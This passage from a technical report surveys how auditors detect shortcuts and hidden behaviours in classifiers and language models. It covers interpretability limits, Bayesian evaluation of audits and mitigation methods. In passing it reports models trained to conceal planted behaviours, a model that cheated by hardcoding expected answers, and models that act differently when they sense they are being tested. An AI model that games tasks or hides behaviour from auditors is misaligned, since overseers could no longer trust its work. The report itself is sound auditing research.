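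The agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competition problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might have done better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between having evidence and using it to narrow.

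Some of the prompting results reflect recovery of the training data. When a model had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, asking it to continue unformatted text succeeded in 86.6 percent of attempts, because it could reproduce text like those documents. A model learns a shortcut from examples, not from a document that describes it, so the models trained on conversations are the closer comparison. The prompting tools gained much less on these models. After the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

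*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests a different approach on the same benchmark, adding trained weights that make a model report what it has learned to do. The approach succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, compared with 44 percent for the best tool that reads or changes activations.

Prompting alone may sometimes work because the model reveals the bias in its output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical language models with planted biases based on a patient's race, gender or age, similar to the cues in this report's earlier examples. An auditing agent found the race bias most often and the age bias least often. Without internal tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A classifier that outputs only a label gives an auditor no such reasoning to read. To remove this advantage, *Pando* (2026) uses models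 that decide from ten named fields according to a planted rule that the conversation alone can't reveal. It reports negative results for current internal methods, even in this simplified setting.

### The results side by side

| Study | Was the cue known? | What the auditor had | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, user study | No | Predictions and explanations | No method led to rejection | Clean model got a median of 3 or 4 out of 5 |
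| Adebayo and colleagues, user study | Yes | The same, plus a warning about cues | Only TCAV led to rejection | Clean model got a median of 3 or 4 |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Not named, but present in the labelled networks | 140 labelled networks per cue | 57% to 100% of explanations classified correctly | Included in that accuracy |
| Denain and Steinhardt | No | 50 ordinary images, 12 clean networks | 1 to 4 of 4 networks | About 1 in 13 expected |
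| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Images with the watermark | Watermark highlighted | Watermark highlighted almost as much |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | One of eight options | Synthesised or selected images | At most 50%, chance 12.5% | Not measured |
| Casper and colleagues, 2024 | No | The altered network and any other means | 15 of 20 guesses | Not measured |
| Bolaños and colleagues | No | Clips and the classifier's outputs | 3 of 4 named, 1 vaguely | None by the study's count |
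| Sheshadri and colleagues | No | Chat and one tool | 22% to 58% of attempts | Not measured |

Several of these rates are based on very few models. Integrated gradients detected all four cue-trained networks, but a method with a true hit rate of 47 percent would do that 1 time in 20. The sound study had six classifiers without a shortcut, and a method that raises false alarms for 39 percent of such classifiers would have a 1 in 20 chance of raising none for those six.

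The lack of false-alarm rates is a bigger gap. In AuditBench, every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't show what the agent would have reported about a model without one. An auditor with a single model needs the false-alarm rate to know how seriously to take a warning.

### How far planted cues resemble natural ones

The planted cues in most of these tests are probably easier to find than real faults. Networks tend to learn triggers very strongly, and Casper and colleagues warn that triggers may be much easier to find. Adebayo and colleagues accepted only networks that followed the cue at least 85 percent of the time. However, two entries in the competition found all four secret triggers, even though these changed the prediction for only 18 to 40 percent of images.

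An audit's success also depends on whether the cue looks out of place. Anyone can see that a chair has nothing to do with salmon, but a reviewer might accept water as part of the waterbird concept because the two really do go together. The best direct evidence is the grey-square test by Anders and colleagues, whose method succeeded when the square was a backdoor but not when it was an ordinary cue.

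How easily internal methods can reveal a behaviour planted in a language model depends heavily on how it was planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found this by comparing 61 models trained by seven methods to show the same behaviours about equally strongly. A more realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* concludes that the traces it found are artificially strong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of internal tools measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

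The language-model tests are in one respect harder than an audit for shortcuts, because the AuditBench models were trained to conceal their behaviour. A classifier that learned gender from biographies had no such training, so the low success rates in those tests may understate what an auditor could achieve on an ordinary shortcut.

The sound study comes closest to natural conditions, because its cues came from real recordings and the researchers checked whether each classifier had learned them. But they made sure that every target clip contained the companion sound. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, and a cue that rare would have appeared in about 6 of the 30 clips that the procedure summarises for each class.

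## What internal inspection cannot settle

A network's weights determine its output for every input, including inputs nobody has collected. If one classifier follows profession and another follows gender, they will disagree about some female professors, so they must differ internally. An auditor who has the weights therefore has enough information to work out what the model would do with any biography. The difficulty is in extracting and interpreting that information.

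IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Some use a method called the Clock algorithm, and others use a less intuitive one called Pizza. Both methods solve the task, so an internal difference between two networks doesn't mean they will ever give different answers.

### Three obstacles

In some settings, the cue and the intended concept always occur together in use. Suppose a hospital scans every femur with one machine and every abdomen with another. A classifier that only detects which machine was used will label the body part correctly for as long as this arrangement lasts. An auditor might find by inspection that the classifier relies on the machine, but cannot tell from the weights or the images whether this will ever cause an error, because that depends on which machines the hospital buys later.

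In other settings, the shortcut and the intended rule give different outputs, but only on inputs that the auditor can't produce. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An auditor can type "2032" into a prompt today, but can't collect that year's news or software, which the model might use to check the date. Nor can an auditor collect data from a scanner that no one has built yet. The weights already determine how the model would respond to such inputs, so better methods of analysis could help.

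Even when every earlier step of the audit has gone well and the auditor has found the feature that decides the output, they may be unable to tell what it represents. Suppose a feature is active on every biography of a female nurse and on none of a male professor. It could detect women, nurses, or only women who are nurses, and these biographies alone may not show which.

### Ambiguous data give ambiguous names

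Auditors usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most, so those inputs limit how specific the name can be. General text helps because it includes female professors and male nurses, although Marks doubts that SHIFT needed it. But auditors see only a few passages for each feature. If nine in ten nurses in the text are women, and gender doesn't affect how strongly a nurse feature activates, its top ten passages will all be about women 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 30 passages, the figure falls to 4 percent.

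A name can also fit one dataset and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the same unmodified BERT model on four collections of sentences and looked at which sentences activated its final-layer units most. Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection, but the meaning changed:

| Collection | Sentences that most activated unit 221 |
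|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

This was typical. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a unit, compared with 14 percent of the sets chosen at random. The units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

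Random directions in the activations did as well as units, with patterns in 82 percent of sets. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain these patterns partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together and each collection has its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and resemble one another.

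Researchers in one study distinguished *global* concepts, which a direction represents everywhere, from *dataset-level* concepts, which it represents only within one collection. They tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. In the novels, this happened for 27 percent of unit-word pairs. The trend went the same way in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for about 6 percent of pairs, roughly twice the share expected if the collections were unrelated. Some meanings carry over between collections, but most of these trends did not.

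This makes it harder for an auditor to choose text. General text can separate gender from profession, but a name based on it may not apply to the biographies the classifier receives. The safest name fits both kinds of text.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a threat when the examples come from The Pile, which combines many different sources. Every set of top examples in the study came from at least two of those sources, so a consistent pattern is stronger evidence of what a unit does. The study also focused on units that predict a particular next word, whose behaviour should vary less with context. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

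Sparse features should be less vulnerable than units, since autoencoders are meant to find directions with one meaning each. But the list of features depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders that penalize active features, like those Marks and colleagues used, were more stable than the newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a feature list is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

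The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can learn to reconstruct activations well from relatively little data but needs more before its features become reproducible, so one that reconstructs well may still produce different features in another run. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which tries to avoid dependence on outside datasets, notes that changing the training settings can also change the features. Groups of features may be more reliable than single ones, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the spaces they span are reproducible although individual features vary with the seed.

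An auditor can repeat the analysis with a second autoencoder. The two lists of features needn't match exactly, but they should lead to the same conclusion about gender.

### Truth and what people believe

With gender, a reader can see whether a passage is about a woman. Marks describes a case without that advantage, in which an auditor must tell apart two classifiers that agree on every statement people can reliably check. One labels statements by whether they are true, as far as a very capable model can tell, and the other by whether smart people think they are true.

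Marks expects that an auditor could find the features behind each classifier's answers but would fail to name them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart people" would respond to the same statements wherever people know the answer. The auditor could collect statements to which the two features respond differently, as the relaxed version of the problem allows, but nobody could say which feature matched the truth. Statements that people believed in 1800 and reject today don't help much either, because they separate truth from past opinion but not from the opinion of well-informed people now.

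So reading features might only replace a hard question about the model's behaviour with an equally hard one about its features. There could still be indirect clues. Someone replying to Marks pointed out that a classifier choosing its answer using a feature for how smart the asker is would be a warning sign. Marks is more hopeful about some related problems, such as a classifier that judges whether a vault is secure by what the vault's cameras will show. Its answer always depends on the cameras, and that dependence should be much easier to recognise than a dependence on opinion.

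Some experiments are more encouraging about truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

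Mallen and Belrose then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob. The best type of probe identified the correct answers with an average AUROC of 72, compared with 59 for the models' output. With Alice in the prompt, the models' output reached 80 on hard questions, so the probes recovered much of the performance lost with Bob. On addition, the probes scored 72 and the output only 30. The probes worked best in the middle layers, since those in later layers sometimes reproduced the model's wrong answer.

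These results show that a probe can find the correct answer in a model that is about to output a wrong one, but not that it can separate truth from human belief. Bob's rule gives wrong answers even to easy questions, so the correct labels for those questions rule it out. In Marks's example, human belief matches the correct label on every easy question, so a probe for belief would fit the training data as well as a probe for truth.

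Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that they did not test a model that never tracks the truth but goes wrong only where people can't check. Their models tracked the truth whenever Alice was present. The models may also have been unusually easy to read, because the fine-tuning deliberately changed them as little as possible, and *The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that such choices matter.

Mallen and Belrose also tested a detector that had no examples of Bob. It learned what the probes' outputs usually look like across all layers on easy questions with Alice, and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 94. Auditors can use a detector like this without identifying any feature, but its flags don't show them what is unusual. An unfamiliar name in the prompt might account for part of the score, which the researchers could test by adding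 a third character for whom the models answer truthfully.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when the features have clear names, more than one explanation may fit how the model combines them. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them, they found 159 mappings that fitted.

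One function can have several descriptions. XOR, for example, can mean "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These descriptions agree on all four possible inputs, so choosing the wrong one would not cause a wrong prediction.

The consequences are worse when the auditor has only ambiguous data. Take the earlier score of 6*g* + 2*p* for gender and profession, where a positive total means "nurse". The gender part and the profession part each reproduce its answers on every ambiguous biography:

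| Circuit | Female nurse | Male professor | Female professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classifier, 6*g* + 2*p* | 8 | −8 | 4 |
| Gender part, 6*g* | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Profession part, 2*p* | 2 | −2 | −2 |

An auditor who found the profession part first could report that the classifier uses profession and that this circuit always gives the right label. That report would be badly misleading, because the whole classifier labels female professors as nurses. Changing the pronouns would help, as would comparing scores instead of labels, since scores of 2 and 8 are far apart.

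Méloux and colleagues discuss two replies. The pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts the model's behavior and lets people change it. This is reasonable for XOR, where the predictions cover every input. In the biography example, the profession circuit passes on all the data the auditor has but fails on the data that matter. The other reply is to demand more of an explanation, such as meeting several complementary criteria. That should rule out some candidates, but if the auditor checks the criteria only on ambiguous data, both parts of the classifier could still remain as possible explanations.

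Later studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to tiny networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make when looking for a circuit. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the analyst's choices affected the explanation of what the model does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that seemed to explain an answer in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

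A classifier with a shortcut is usually very confident on ambiguous data, but part of that confidence can come from there being two sufficient reasons for the same answer, as in the table. The second result may therefore be less reassuring for audits than it sounds. Repeating the experiment on models trained with a known cue would be useful.

### Can mechanisms always be told apart?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, has asked a more general question. If a model can produce the same output in two different ways, is there always an efficient procedure for determining which way produced it on a given occasion? For a bird classifier, the procedure would determine whether a particular picture was labelled "waterbird" because of the bird or the water.

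ARC's best example of a difficult case comes from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing another number *a* and seeing whether

*aⁿ* − *a* is a multiple of *n*

Every prime passes the Fermat test, and very few other numbers do. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of *a*, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Primes and numbers like 561 pass for different reasons, and a model that had learned only the Fermat test would contain no sign of the difference. Mathematicians have efficient tests that separate the two, but there is no obvious way to derive them from the Fermat test alone.

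When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem, it had no example of clearly distinct mechanisms that known efficient procedures could not tell apart. Even so, the researcher who wrote the account guessed only a 20 percent chance that a general theorem would hold and be strong enough for ARC's purposes. There has been little progress on the part that matters most to auditors, which is detecting good results obtained "for the wrong reasons." *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

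Most known shortcuts are much easier to detect than the primality example. Networks usually have separate internal signals for water and birds, which is why retraining the last layer can work. The primality example shows only that such separation isn't guaranteed. Deliberate concealment would be even harder to detect, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Behavioural tests alone wouldn't solve the problem either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that a finite set of tests can't uniquely identify the rule a model follows when the model can react to signs of being tested.

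### How little is fully understood

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small models published in January 2026, gives an idea of how far researchers are from fully understanding a network. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and one family's task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

For two numbers, *x* and then *y*, this means finding the smaller one. ARC's researchers understood the trained network well enough to build a perfect version by hand, with two units and ten weights. After the first number, the units hold max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), whose difference is *x*. After the second, they hold

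max(0, *y* − *x*)  and  max(0, *x* − *y*)

The network scores the first position as *y* − *x* and the second as *x* − *y*, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. The trained network does nearly the same. The researchers calculated from its weights alone that it should make about one error in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Did ARC fully understand it? |
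|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

In the 432-weight network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one. They couldn't analyze most of the other units this way, which have denser connections. ARC counts a network as understood only if its accuracy can be deduced from the weights about as well as its training would lead one to expect, and the partial description wasn't enough to do that. ARC thinks even an estimate as good as one from running the network on random sequences would be a major research breakthrough.

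Pythia-70M, the small language model behind the biography classifier, has about 160,000 times as many weights as this network. An auditor may still be able to find out whether the classifier uses gender, which is a much narrower question than how it works. Marks and colleagues did this without understanding most of the model. But an audit that examines only part of a network can't guarantee that the rest contains no other shortcut.

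### What an estimate from the weights would say

An algorithm that estimated accuracy from an explanation of the network would avoid the problem of naming features. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that such an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

The main attraction of internal inspection is that it could detect very rare failures. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

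But every estimate depends on a distribution of inputs that someone has to specify. AlgZoo draws its inputs from a standard normal distribution. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu studied a model that finds the largest of several whole numbers, and for simplicity considered only inputs with no repeated numbers. With three numbers from 1 to 10, that excludes 280 of the 1,000 possible inputs, so even an exact result would not show how the model handles ties.

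The auditor's choice of input distribution also determines whether an accuracy estimate reveals a shortcut. If a classifier uses gender to distinguish professors from nurses, and the chosen distribution contains only male professors and female nurses, even an exact calculation gives 100 percent accuracy. A formal proof would have the same limitation, because it would cover only the distribution the auditor specified.

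An estimate also requires a definition of the right answer. A formula can define the second-largest number in a list, but not whether a biography describes a nurse. An auditor who could specify realistic biographies of female professors, and label them correctly, could generate some and run the classifier on them. The estimate would be worth the extra work mainly when failures are too rare to find that way.

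ARC hopes these methods will yield more than a single number. *returning to arc*, a 2026 post by its executive director, argues that understanding why a model is accurate on its training data would let us predict when changes in the data will reduce that accuracy. Such an understanding could also reveal shortcuts. Suppose we have a proof that a classifier is right about every ambiguous biography. If its score is 4*p*, the proof follows from the definition of the label, but if its score is 4*g*, the proof must also use the fact that *g* = *p* in these data, which identifies the shortcut.

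This idea is promising but far from practical use. The post says that people have no hope of soon using GPT-5.6's internal workings to explain how often it solves simple, randomly generated maths problems. It gives less than even odds that good explanations will be feasible to find. ARC has also spent little time on real-world data, which it would have to describe partly from samples. A 2026 contest it ran with AIcrowd used networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, because doing the same for trained networks is "remarkably hard".

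### Whether a feature is spurious depends on the purpose

The proof that the gender classifier relies on a shortcut works only because someone has defined the right answer as *p*. If someone defined it as *g* instead, both networks would stay the same, but the classifier with the score 4*g* would no longer need an extra assumption and the one with the score 4*p* would.

In real models, too, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the intended task. Marks and colleagues' original classifier would be fairly good at sorting biographies by gender, and for that task its nursing features would be the problem. Relying on chest drains is a serious fault in a system meant to find patients whose collapsed lungs are still untreated, but a drain is useful evidence for a researcher counting past cases in an archive of X-rays.

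The training data can't show which task the model was meant to learn, because ambiguous labels fit both the intended task and the shortcut. A written description of the task usually can, and a language model could apply it to a list of features, but someone still has to write it. ARC's plan treats this as a separate component, a precise definition of which outputs are good, and the researcher who describes the plan considers it the most neglected part.

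Even a clear task description can leave open whether a classifier should use certain features. "Say whether this person is a professor or a nurse" makes gender irrelevant, but it doesn't settle whether to remove a feature for the word "nursing". That feature is good evidence for most nurses but misleading for a professor of nursing. The choice depends on how many such professors the classifier will be used on and how much it matters to classify them correctly.

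## Acting on the result

How much an audit's result should affect the decision whether to use the model depends on how likely a shortcut was before the audit, how often the method detects shortcuts that exist, and how often it raises false alarms.

### What a clean result is worth

Let π be the probability of a shortcut before the audit, *H* the method's hit rate and *F* its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

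P(shortcut | alarm) = π*H* / ( π*H* + (1 − π)*F* )

P(shortcut | clean) = π(1 − *H*) / ( π(1 − *H*) + (1 − π)(1 − *F*) )

Suppose the prior probability of a shortcut is 30 percent, and the method has a hit rate of 25 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 13, as the weaker methods that Denain and Steinhardt tested did. Of 2,600 models, 780 would have a shortcut and 1,820 wouldn't. The method would flag 195 of the models with a shortcut and 140 of those without one, so a flag raises the probability of a shortcut from 30 to 58 percent. It would pass 585 models with a shortcut and 1,680 without one, so a clean result lowers the probability only to 26 percent.

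The hit rate is very uncertain because it comes from one detection among four networks. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent, and over that range the probability of a shortcut after a clean result could be anywhere from 8 to 32 percent.

Integrated gradients detected all four cue-trained networks with each of three measures of heatmap similarity. Using a hit rate of 100 percent would make a clean result proof that there is no shortcut, and four networks are too few to support that. A common correction adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, which gives 5 out of 6, or 83 percent.

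| Assumed hit rate | Where it comes from | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Integrated gradients on backdoors, 1 of 6 | 28% | 48% |
| 25% | Weaker methods on cues, 1 of 4 | 26% | 58% |
| 47% | Low estimate for 4 of 4 | 20% | 72% |
| 83% | Corrected estimate for 4 of 4 | 7% | 82% |

Even 83 percent is probably generous, since it belongs to whichever of five methods happened to do best on these four networks.

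Repeating a weak audit doesn't help much. If each audit has a 25 percent chance of detecting a shortcut that is present, it takes eleven audits to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5 percent, and that assumes their results are independent. Methods that all read the same activations are likely to miss the same cues.

### What a few examples add

Suppose a classifier that uses the cue is right on 10 percent of disambiguating examples, and one that uses the intended concept is right on 90 percent. A correct answer is then nine times as likely from the second classifier as from the first, and three in a row are 9³, or 729, times as likely if the examples are independent. If the probability of a shortcut again starts at 30 percent, one correct answer lowers it to 4.5 percent, about as far as eleven clean results from the weak audit would. Three correct answers lower it to 0.06 percent.

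The examples may not be independent. Three biographies from the same university's website could share a phrase that pushes the classifier towards "professor", and in the worst case they count as one example and favour the concept-user by only 9 to 1. The auditor also needs both kinds of exception, female professors and male nurses. Three female professors would not expose a classifier that answers "nurse" only for female nurses, because it gets every female professor right and every male nurse wrong. Partial reliance on the shortcut is harder to rule out. Against a classifier that is right on 60 percent of the exceptions, three correct answers favour the concept-user by only 3.4 to 1.

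Labelled exceptions to a shortcut are much more informative than a clean audit, so the best use of an internal audit may be to decide which exceptions to collect. If one biography in a hundred breaks the pattern, an auditor choosing biographies at random would need to read about 300 to find three. An auditor whose feature list pointed to pronouns could instead search for "she" near "lecturer". False alarms matter much less when the audit is used this way, because each one wastes only a few labels.

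When a cue is impossible to search for, the auditor has to find a new source of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the available sources don't differ in how the cue behaves, the intended concept can remain unidentifiable even with unlimited data. A few sources that differ enough can be more informative than many similar ones. In one class of problems, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts the number to a quarter. A small set of scans from another manufacturer's machine could therefore be more useful than thousands from the usual one.

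### Training heads that disagree

An auditor with unlabelled inputs but no suspect can let a network look for the informative ones. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their method DivDis. It trains one network with several heads, all of which must fit the training labels while giving different answers on the unlabelled inputs. Training minimises

Σ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

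where *L* is each head's error on the labelled data, *I* is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, and *R* stops a head from giving nearly every input the same label. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head could reverse every answer of another on the unlabelled data and still rely on the same feature.

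For the biographies, one head could follow gender and another profession. On unlabelled texts with equal numbers of each combination of gender and profession, the two heads' answers are independent, so *I* is zero. The method then ranks the texts by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the method keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on training data in which the cue always matched the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

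| Task | Cue | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA, mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |

DivDis did better with four labelled examples than two other methods did with 128. The gain was small on a natural cue, the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the AUROC for patients without drains rose from 71.7 to 73.7.

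DivDis produces a new classifier and provides no direct evidence about the suspect one. But the examples it selects for labelling are the ones an auditor needs, and running the suspect classifier on them takes seconds.

The main weakness of DivDis is its sensitivity to the choice of unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis works best when cue and label are unrelated in those data, and that accuracy can fall by up to 30 points otherwise. With the biographies, for example, if 90 percent of the unlabelled texts fit the training pattern, the gender and profession heads agree 90 percent of the time and *I* is 0.53 bits, so training penalises the pair of heads the auditor wants. An auditor who had identified the cue through an internal audit could rebalance the texts first. Lee and colleagues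 balanced the X-rays in this way, choosing equal numbers with and without drains.

The choice of pretrained network also matters. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and that adding more heads did not make up the difference.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and weight each by e^(−*m*), where *m* is its number of mistakes on the labelled examples. A head with three more mistakes than another gets about a twentieth of the other's weight, a far more cautious update than 729 to 1. In models that score chatbot replies, one to five examples per user were enough for large gains. The method worked less well when the inputs had changed a lot, since no weighting helps if no head has learned a suitable rule.

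### Writing the examples

For text, an auditor can generate exceptions instead of finding them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the whole process:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the training data.
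3. A screening step checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The program confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The classifier's probability for the suspected label, before and after the edit, shows whether it used the pattern.

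On MNLI, 625 proposals were reduced to ten patterns. Editing examples confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Removing word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by 15 percentage points on average. When people checked 100 edited examples, 94 still had the right label.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 patterns of emotional words in two sentiment classifiers and confirmed none as shortcuts. This is the right result because sentiment classifiers are supposed to use such words, and an edit that preserves a review's sentiment has to leave other words that express it.

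The one MNLI pattern that neither model appeared to use was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9-point drop for a negation pattern they confirmed. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few edits to reach significance. An auditor should record such a cue as undetermined.

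The confirmed patterns also helped repair the model. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these patterns raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, about the same as Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with hand-labelled groups.

If the data is purely ambiguous, an auditor should skip step 3 and the optional filter in step 2, and go straight to the edits, such as changing the pronouns in a nurse's biography. Step 3 can't be done because no professor's biography in the training set refers to its subject as "she". The filter discards any pattern found in nearly all examples of a class, on the assumption that the pattern defines the class, so it could discard "she" for nurses.

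The method can find only cues that fit into a short program, which excludes topic and style. On CivilComments, its patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups recorded in the dataset, missing male and female.

### Pruning what the data don't exercise

Sometimes an auditor can neither collect nor write exceptions and has no suspect to remove by ablating sparse features. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, propose weakening everything that trusted data don't use. They consider a user who receives a finished model and has a small set of clean examples, on which both the answers and the explanations look right. For each unit *i*, the basic version multiplies the activation *a*ᵢ by

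*c*ᵢ = E[*a*ᵢ²] / ( E[*a*ᵢ²] + λ )

where E is the average over the clean examples. With λ = 0.1, a unit whose average squared activation is 1 keeps 91 percent of its strength, one at 0.01 keeps 9 percent, and one that never activates disappears. A better version applies the same rule to the main components of the activations, since one unit can serve both a good rule and a bad one.

One test of pruning used a film-review classifier trained after a stock sentence about the writer's "unrefined opinion" was added to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The classifier was then pruned using 2,000 reviews without the sentence.

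| Test reviews | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentence added to all | 50% | 88.8% |

Pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.3 points and removed nearly all the damage caused by the cue. Results on images were less consistent. For skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured patch, accuracy on patched images rose by more than 10 points but stayed below accuracy on clean ones. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images barely changed accuracy on patched ones. No method helped with images of mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame around the picture.

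The auditor sees only the harm from pruning, because the benefit appears on inputs missing from the available data. Linhardt and colleagues therefore suggest pruning as strongly as possible without lowering validation accuracy by more than 1 to 5 percent.

This approach requires data without the cue, but every ambiguous biography contains it. Suppose the activations are (*g*, *p*), for gender and profession. On the ambiguous biographies these are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so all the variation lies along (1, 1), and pruning down to the main components removes the perpendicular direction (1, −1). A female professor's activations are (1, −1). Full pruning reduces them to (0, 0), and any classifier without a constant term then gives her a score of zero. A sound classifier can no longer label her correctly, and a faulty one becomes undecided. Pruning suits a hospital that buys a model trained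 on tagged X-rays and whose own X-rays are all untagged.

### Restricting use or declining to certify

Another option is to use the model only where the pattern from training still holds. A hospital that scans each body part on its own machine could do this, provided someone reviews the decision when the hospital buys a new machine.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests keeping many functions that fit the training data and deferring to a person wherever they disagree. If a gender head and a profession head disagree on 5 percent of incoming biographies, a person reads those. This helps only if the heads follow different rules, and McCoy's BERT runs show that retraining with new random seeds may not produce such heads. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring a pruned model in use by comparing it with the original. Inputs on which the two differ are also worth labelling, since they can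 gradually supply the examples the audit lacked.

Whether to certify the model depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose using a model with a shortcut would do ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Using the model is then worthwhile only if the probability that it has a shortcut is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The weak audit can't change the decision, because even a clean result only lowers that probability from 30 to 26 percent. The auditor should decline to certify the model, and can say that a few correct answers on labelled exceptions would be enough to reconsider.

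### What an audit report should state

Readers can repeat these calculations only if the auditor reports what went into them. The entries below show what a report on the original biography classifier might contain.

| Item | Entry |
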